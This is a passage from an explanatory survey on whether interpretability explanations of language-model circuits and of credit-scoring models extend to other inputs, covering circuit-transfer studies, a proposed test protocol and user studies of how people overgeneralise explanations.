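Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Ablating a task's own neurons does much more harm than ablating another task's, so a recurring neuron is better evidence about the task. But few neurons recur, and more than 95% of a typical prompt's circuit is missing from the task's circuit. Some of the missing neurons may matter only for that prompt, and others may be noise, since the procedure keeps 10% of the neurons regardless of how many matter for the prompt.

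Indirect object identification was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this task further in Gemma 2 2B, using learned features (like those in attribution graphs) instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. The second ablation probably removed many more features, so the two effects are not directly comparable.

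Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. If near neighbours are written from one template, the features they share may therefore encode only that template and reveal little about how the model chooses its answer.

Addition was a different kind of exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some component circuits therefore contain parts that are fairly specific to one task. The main results held when the researchers replaced each part's activity with an average value instead of zero. However, they did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks with long answers.

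### Different circuits that do the same job

Disagreement between circuits also needs a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model has to predict D. The study kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control with a natural mixture of tokens. It ran the circuit search three times per condition on each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and so produced 75 circuits.

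The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for one band also worked on the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also returned different circuits that did the same job.

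A researcher who finds different circuits for two neighbouring prompts should repeat the search on each prompt, with new random choices where the method allows them. This checks whether the circuits differ more between the two prompts than between repeated searches on the same prompt.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small models on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and another required it to recall a memorised pair of tokens. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the trained models, and the researchers' usual procedure detected the difference when run on these six.

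They also found that one common way of testing circuits is too lenient, because it keeps every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. A circuit can therefore appear to transfer to a neighbour because of connections that are not part of the explanation.

### Using neighbours to explain one query

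Similar prompts can also help a researcher find a better circuit for the original prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for a small set of connections that accounts for a model's answer to one query. Its method, Best-of-N sampling, has four steps.

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the query.
2. Score every connection in the model on the query, then again on each paraphrase, using EAP-IG.
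3. Build a separate circuit from each set of scores by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections.
4. Test all the circuits on the original query and keep the most faithful one.

The source of the paraphrases depended on the task. GPT-4o reworded questions from ARC and from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For arithmetic, the researchers reordered the numbers, and for indirect object identification, they took nine other prompts from the dataset.

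The usual faithfulness score was unstable on single exam questions, partly because its denominator can be close to zero. Wu and Barez therefore use

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(G) - m(C)}{m(G) - m(G')}\right|,\, 1\right),$$

where $m(G)$ is the full model's score on the query, $m(C)$ is the circuit's score on it, and $m(G')$ is the full model's score on the corrupted query. If the full model scores 3 on the query and −1 on the corrupted version, a circuit that scores 2 has an NDF of 0.75. A circuit that scores 5 has an NDF of 0.5, because overshooting the model's score also counts as an error.

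Wu and Barez compared three ways of using the scores on MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A circuit based on scores from the query alone needed about 200,000 connections (52% of the model's total) to reach an average NDF of 0.6. Averaging the scores over the query and its paraphrases did no better. Best-of-N needed only 5,000 connections (1.3%). They suggest that averaging may give too little weight to connections that matter only for the original query.

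The neighbours therefore improved the explanation of the original query by supplying alternative circuits, not through their average. This improvement alone does not show that the explanation generalises, because the method chooses the circuit that scores best on the original query, and adding candidates can never lower the best score. If a paraphrase's circuit scores best, it transfers from that paraphrase to the query. That result does not show how many of the other circuits would transfer, or whether the chosen circuit explains the other paraphrases.

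Part of the improvement came from having more candidates. On astronomy questions, Wu and Barez also found small, faithful circuits by adding random noise to the original scores or by swapping some of the connections at random, though paraphrases gave better results. The best of ten entirely random circuits did much worse, with an NDF of about 0.2 until the circuits exceeded 50,000 connections.

Wu and Barez also tested the circuits on an effect that they hadn't used to choose them. On 32 prompts, GPT-2 Small strongly preferred the pronoun that fits a gender stereotype. For each prompt, they ablated the gender-related features they found in the most faithful of ten circuits, then did the same for the least faithful. The preference fell by an average of 0.81 logits (units of the model's raw score for a token) with the best circuits and by 0.23 with the worst. The reduction per feature was also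 about five times as large for the best circuits, so the number of features removed doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also looked for connections that recur across neighbours. For one indirect object prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 connections each. One came from the prompt, five from its neighbours, and one from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 connections. Two random sets of this size would share about eight, and seven random sets would almost certainly share none. The overlap is good evidence that the circuits are not random, but the 66 connections could still be ones the model uses for unrelated tasks.

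### Predicting which answers will be correct

An explanation that holds for new prompts should help predict something about them that the researcher hasn't yet checked. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) aimed to make such predictions in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: digits (as in "44 + 22 ="), English words, Spanish words and Italian words.

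1. Pair each problem with a version in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus.
2. Record the model's own answer to both versions, and score each neuron by how much it contributes to the model's preference for one answer over the other. This works even if both answers are wrong.
3. Average the scores over the problems in digits and keep the top 1% of neurons. These are the numeric circuit.
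4. For each problem in words, add up the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit. The total, called the loading, measures how strongly the problem engages the circuit.
5. Check whether the model answers problems with a high loading correctly more often.

The table shows the results for the three formats in words. For problems in digits, median accuracy was 87.4%.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Models in which loading predicted correct answers | Median correlation in those models |
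|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 11 of 13 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 9 of 13 | 0.29 |

Two random sets each containing 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant.

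On individual problems, the model almost always answered incorrectly when the problem hardly engaged the numeric circuit. A correct answer was more likely when the problem engaged the circuit strongly, but still far from certain. The circuit may work correctly while the model makes another mistake, such as misreading a number word.

Failure is easy to predict in some formats because accuracy is low. In Italian, always predicting that a typical model will fail would be right 93% of the time. The near-certain failures are more informative in English, where a typical model answers more than a third of the problems correctly.

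Because the neuron scores are estimates, de Varda and colleagues also checked the item-level result by intervening on the numeric circuit. They ran the model on the sign-flipped problem but gave the circuit's neurons the values they had on the original problem. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much larger than for random neurons from the same layers.

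In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared loading with other predictors of correctness, including entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. Entropy was clearly better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Loading still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity on problems written in digits.

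A numeric circuit found using only problems the model got wrong did not predict the model's accuracy in other formats. The researchers had 400 such problems and 1,600 that the model got right, so this circuit may also have been noisier. Circuits found using problems in words worked as well, provided the researchers balanced the samples so that the model had answered 80% of the problems correctly. This fits the idea that the formats share some arithmetic machinery.

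The controls did not include a circuit for a task unrelated to arithmetic, so loading could partly measure activity that the model needs for any task. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits are fairly specific, which suggests the numeric circuit may be too, but they used different models and a different way of choosing neurons.

A mechanism can also predict a model's success when the background of a prompt changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers used ordinary prompts to locate the activity that represents the comparison. They then changed the dollar sign to a lira sign, which made the model less accurate.

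To predict whether an answer to a changed prompt was correct, they copied this activity into prompts that the model had already answered correctly. If the model then repeated its answer to the changed prompt, it had probably used the known mechanism to produce that answer, and the answer was more likely to be right. Across five tasks, this method raised average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one.

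### A test protocol

These studies suggest a protocol for extending a circuit from one prompt to others. The starting point could be, for example, a circuit for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to".

1. Fix the explanation in advance. Write down the circuit, the prompts it should cover, the measure of success and the score that counts as a pass. If the circuit was the best of several candidates, use new prompts for all the remaining steps.
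2. Test near neighbours. Change the names, the place and the object, but keep the wording and the order of the names. Apply the circuit unchanged and keep only the connections that belong to it.
3. Test distant members of the class. Reverse the order of the names, reword the sentence or translate it, to separate a class-wide explanation from one that holds only for a cluster. Changing one thing at a time helps show where the explanation stops working.
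4. Test similar instances outside the class. "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought a bottle of" shares most of its words with the original, but the answer is a drink instead of a name. Ablating the circuit should do much less harm here. If it does as much, the circuit probably consists largely of general machinery.
5. Compare the circuit with random and rival explanations. Rivals include a circuit of the same size for another task and a circuit that a different method found for the same prompt.
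6. Predict a behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Before checking the answers to new prompts, write down which ones the model will get wrong, or how its answer will change after an intervention. Compare the predictions with those from a simple measure such as entropy.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal test for the random comparison in step 5. The test draws random circuits and counts how many are less faithful than the proposed one. If the proposed circuit is more faithful than all of 29 random circuits, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of the population they were drawn from.

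Beating random circuits is a low standard. Shi and colleagues also devised three strict tests: whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it removes all the information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in it is necessary. Of the four published circuits from trained models that they tested, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years passed none. They nevertheless describe all four as far from random.

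The next table shows which steps of the protocol each of the three main studies included. The columns are, in order, Li and Subramani, Wu and Barez, and de Varda and colleagues.

| Step | Component and neuron circuits | Single-query circuits | Arithmetic formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the explanation | Yes | No, chosen by its score on the query | Yes |
| 2. Near neighbours | Yes, new prompts from the same task | In part, as a source of circuits | In part, problems in digits for one model |
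| 3. Distant members | Not separately | No | Yes, problems in words |
| 4. Similar instances outside the class | Yes, including tasks with the same multiple-choice format | No | No |
| 5. Random or rival explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. New prediction | No | In part, the effect of removing gender features | Yes, whether each answer is correct |

No study carried out both step 4 and step 6 in full. The arithmetic study could add step 4 by finding a circuit for short word problems that need no calculation, such as choosing which of two people arrived first. If that circuit predicted correct sums as well as the numeric circuit did, the predictions would not support an explanation specific to arithmetic.

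## User studies: how people extend an explanation to other cases

A researcher can test whether an explanation holds for similar inputs, but most people who read explanations cannot. A loan applicant or a doctor has to judge which other cases an explanation covers, and may extend it to cases where it does not hold or fail to extend it to cases where it does. Researchers can detect the first error only by asking people about cases where the explanation fails, and the second only by asking about cases where it holds and letting people decline to answer.

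### Beliefs about how much a class varies

Nisbett and colleagues studied how people generalise from a few cases, in experiments that did not involve AI. In the first, 46 students imagined exploring an island and finding a bird called a shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Each student read about one, three or 20 examples that shared a property, such as three blue shreebles, then estimated what percentage of the whole kind had that property and gave a reason. The table leaves out students whose reasons mentioned neither uniformity nor variation.

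| Property | Students who said the kind is uniform | Their average estimate | Students who said it varies | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
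| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

For the first three properties, the most common estimate after a single example was 100%. Students generalised less from 20 obese men than from one sample of floridium. The number of examples clearly affected their estimates only for obesity. These results roughly follow the principle that generalising about a uniform class requires fewer examples than generalising about a varied one.

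Beliefs about variation can change without new evidence about the property in question. In a second experiment, 115 University of Michigan students watched videos of individual students making choices, such as whether to wait alone or with others. After each video, they estimated how many of 100 students would make the same choice. Half of the participants had first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university concerned. The list drew attention to what the students there had in common, and participants who wrote one generalised more from the person they saw.

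A reminder about chance can have the opposite effect. In a third experiment, 157 students advised a school-leaver who had preferred one college on a one-day visit but whose friends recommended another. When the story gave no details of how he had planned his visits, 74% advised him to follow his own impression. When he had chosen at random what to see, only 56% did. Random selection made his impressions better evidence, but it also reminded people how small his sample was. Other students, who compared the two versions, usually recognised that random selection gave better evidence.

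The first two experiments had no true percentages to compare with the estimates, so they could not detect either error. They do suggest that someone who believes a model applies the same rule to everyone will generalize from one explanation, as most students did from one sample of floridium.

### Nine people and one credit applicant

Xuan and colleagues found this belief when they interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. In the study's scenario, a neural network gives each applicant for a higher credit limit a score from 0 to 100. It uses six features, such as the percentage of repayments made on time, and the lender approves applicants who score 50 or more. Participants saw three explanations for "Alex", who had scored 31.

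- A feature-importance chart, made with SHAP, showed how much each feature had raised or lowered his score.
- A counterfactual explanation showed the smallest changes that would have led to a different outcome.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how his score would change if one feature varied and the other five stayed the same.

Participants saw the explanations one at a time and, after each, answered the same four questions about Alex: which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt him, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to score 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it lacked the information they needed. For example, all nine participants judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its ICE curve, which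 does not show how much the feature contributed to the current score.

All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves held for other applicants, because they thought the model responded to each feature the same way for everyone. That would be true if the model added up a separate effect for each feature, but not if features interact, as in the GRANITE example, where some instances' curves rose and others fell. Alex's curves did not rule out such a difference between applicants. Xuan and colleagues do not report how much the curves varied, so the assumption may still have been right for some features.

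The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard and asked participants to predict a second applicant's score using only the explanations for Alex. The task tested whether they would recognise that the explanations applied only to Alex. The paper reports that participants applied the trends to the second applicant, but not what scores they predicted, so it does not show how large their errors were.

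The dashboard contained the answers to all four questions about Alex, but it did not reliably correct participants' earlier mistakes. Participants tended to rely on the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One had judged importance from the ICE curves and, because the feature-importance chart seemed to match, concluded that the curves could be read that way. Another could not make sense of the chart and ignored it.

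An ordinary chatbot did not reliably correct the mistakes either. It used a language model to choose an explanation method for each question and then ran that method. One participant asked about the feature-importance chart and received a ranking of features across all applicants, which differed from Alex's. This was direct evidence that Alex's ranking did not hold for everyone, but the participant found it "very confusing". The chatbot had not explained why the original chart could not provide this information.

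Nine interviews can show how people come to extend an explanation too far, but not how often they do so.

### An online study of 316 people

Xuan and colleagues next tested a chatbot that explains the limits of an explanation. Each participant saw either feature-importance charts or ICE curves, in one of three conditions. In the baseline condition, participants had the explanation and a short note on what it showed. In the "scope disclosure" condition, they could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. The third condition used the full system, Explanation Navigator, which did the same and then offered another explanation that could answer the question. Each of the six combinations of explanation type and condition had 51 to 54 participants.

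Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. All participants then answered five questions about each of two new applicants, with the explanations visible but without the chatbot. The explanations contained the answers to four of these ten questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants chose that response.

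| Explanation | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All differences within each row are statistically significant. Random answers to the six feature-importance questions would be correct about 28% of the time, so the baseline group did no better than chance. Explanation Navigator also raised accuracy on questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves, so it did not just make people say "cannot tell" more often.

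One of the five questions about each new applicant concerned other people, such as whether increasing a feature would raise their scores too. Xuan and colleagues combined the answers with those to two other kinds of unanswerable question, so the study has no separate measure of generalisation to other applicants. The baseline ICE group averaged 16.4% on the three kinds combined. Even if its members got every other unanswerable question wrong, they could have been right about other applicants at most 49% of the time. In at least half of their answers about other applicants, they therefore claimed to know something that the curves did not show. The Explanation Navigator group averaged 60.6%, which is compatible with any score on these questions, from 0% to 100%.

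The right answer about other applicants was always "cannot tell", so the study could not detect when participants failed to extend an explanation that did hold for another applicant. It also counted an answer as wrong if the explanation did not support it, even if the answer was true of the model.

Some of the improvement over the baseline may come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the baseline groups. Their instructions also suggested asking whether the explanation covered only this applicant or showed patterns across many, which is close to one of the test questions. These differences can't explain why Explanation Navigator did better than scope disclosure, because both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time.

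Explanation Navigator could also retrieve the k applicants most similar to the one on screen. Comparing Alex's curves with theirs would be a direct way to check whether the explanation generalises, but the study did not test this function separately.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The groups in the online study did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, although the baseline groups misread them far more often. People who extend an explanation too far may therefore not realize that they have misunderstood it.

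Psychologists call a similar effect the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works, but rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations of single predictions create the same illusion about a whole model. They studied people without technical expertise, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online.

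Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A model made of 100 decision trees used seven features to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predictions, and the shading of each feature showed its SHAP score. The researchers expected the explanations to make people feel they understood the model better, and expected people to rate their understanding lower once someone examined it. They report that ratings did fall, and conclude that people who rely on such explanations are prone to an illusion of understanding.

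Chromik and colleagues suggest two reasons why local explanations might have this effect. People may generalize from a few cases and notice that their rule conflicts with other cases only when they have to state it. They may also mistake knowing which features a model uses for knowing how it combines them. SHAP gives each feature a single score, which hides interactions that could make the same feature matter much more for another borrower.

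A fall in people's ratings suggests that they had been overconfident, but it does not show which conclusions they had extended too far. A difficult test might also lower the confidence of someone whose conclusions were correct. A more direct method is to compare how well people think they can generalise with how well they do on a test. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results of such a comparison. With Shapley explanations, people seemed to overestimate their ability to generalise. Counterfactual explanations significantly weakened that ability, perhaps because they focus attention on the features a person can change. People did best with explanations of how the whole algorithm works. A low score on such a test does not show whether people generalised too much or too little.

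### Whether a stated scope helps

Unlike LIME's weights, an anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this difference helps people predict a model's behaviour in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course.

For two tabular datasets, one on income and one on whether released prisoners were rearrested, each student first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. The student then predicted the model's output on ten random new instances, and did so again after seeing one explanation and after seeing a second. The researchers told students to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Students who saw LIME explanations for one dataset saw anchors for the other. In two further tasks, students predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about an image, before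 and after seeing explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues report how often students made a prediction (perceived coverage) and how often those predictions were right (precision). Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of correct predictions per 100 instances, and subtracting that from the number of predictions made gives the number of wrong ones. The table gives correct predictions first and wrong ones second.

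| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 44 and 36 | 61 and 28 | 43 and 0 |
| Income, two explanations | | 71 and 8 | 54 and 8 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 53 and 11 | 54 and 1 | 24 and 1 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | | 46 and 17 | 43 and 2 |
| Questions about the first image | 24 and 15 | 41 and 30 | 30 and 2 |
| Questions about the second image | 21 and 10 | 41 and 13 | 27 and 0 |

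Anchors nearly eliminated wrong predictions in five of the six rows, so students seldom extended an anchor too far. LIME's results were much less consistent. A second LIME explanation reduced errors on the income data but increased them on the rearrest data. For the first image, students made twice as many wrong predictions after seeing LIME explanations as they had with no explanation.

But anchors also led to fewer correct predictions than LIME in every row. On the rearrest data, students made 53 correct predictions per 100 with no explanation and 24 with one anchor. Students who saw an anchor may have declined to answer when general knowledge, or the ten predictions they had already seen, would have been enough. On the income data, two LIME explanations produced more correct predictions than two anchors without producing more wrong ones.

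The results show directly when students extend an explanation too far, because a confident wrong prediction means the student misjudged the model. They are less clear about when students fail to extend an explanation that applies. An "I don't know" is reasonable if the anchor does not apply to the new instance and a missed opportunity if it does, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not report the two cases separately.

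Anchors were also quicker to use. With one explanation of the income model, students took 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 24 thought they would be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with anchors.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Readers may use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict how it will answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question, called a counterfactual. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the person says so, and the counterfactual counts as unsimulatable.

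The paper proposes two measures, precision and generality. Precision is the share of the person's predictions that match the model's actual answers. Generality is the diversity of the questions for which the person can make a prediction. A later paper, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), calculates it as

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x' \neq x''}\,[\alpha(x', x'')],$$

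where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two such questions, and the average covers all pairs.

Suppose a model says one person can't carry a grand piano up a ladder because it is too heavy (the example and its figures are invented). A reader predicts that the model will also answer "no" for an upright piano, a pipe organ and a small car. The two instruments have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the car. Generality is one minus the average similarity, which gives 0.5. If the model answers "no" for the instruments but "yes" for the car, precision is 2/3. If the researcher had asked only about the instruments, which are near neighbours of the grand piano, precision would have been 1 but generality only 0.1.

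An explanation has high generality if it applies to very different questions, even if there are only two of them. One that applies to thousands of nearly identical questions has wide coverage but low generality.

Precision falls when a reader extends an explanation too far, because the reader then makes wrong predictions. Neither measure is a reliable sign that a reader has failed to extend an explanation. Questions for which the reader makes no prediction do not count towards precision, and leaving them out can raise generality. If the reader of the piano explanation made no prediction for the upright piano, only the organ and the car would remain, and generality would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

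The 2025 paper adapts the measures to tasks such as writing, where a model could give many different answers. The reader infers a set of possible outputs, and a prediction is correct if the model's actual output is in the set. A question counts as simulatable only if this set is much smaller than the set of all possible outputs. Otherwise, a reader who ruled nothing out would have perfect precision.

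### Measuring both errors with neighbours

To measure both errors, a researcher could first check which neighbours an explanation holds for. Suppose an ICE curve shows Alex's score rising with his on-time payment rate. The researcher would raise that rate for each of Alex's 20 nearest neighbours and record whether the model's score rises. Participants would then see Alex's curve and the neighbours' profiles, and say which neighbours they expect to show the same trend.

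Suppose that the trend holds for 12 of the 20 neighbours. One participant extends the explanation to all 20. Another extends it to six of the 12 where the trend holds and to two of the eight where it does not. Both are right about 12 neighbours, or 60%, but all eight of the first participant's errors come from extending the explanation too far, while the second extends it too far twice and fails to extend it six times.

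Alex's curve alone gives participants little basis for telling the neighbours apart. A second group could see the same curve with a statement of its scope, such as "holds for applicants with fewer than five loans". If the statement had the same effect as seeing one anchor explanation, this group would less often extend the curve to neighbours for which the trend does not hold. Counting these errors separately from failures to extend the curve to neighbours for which the trend holds would show whether those failures became more common.
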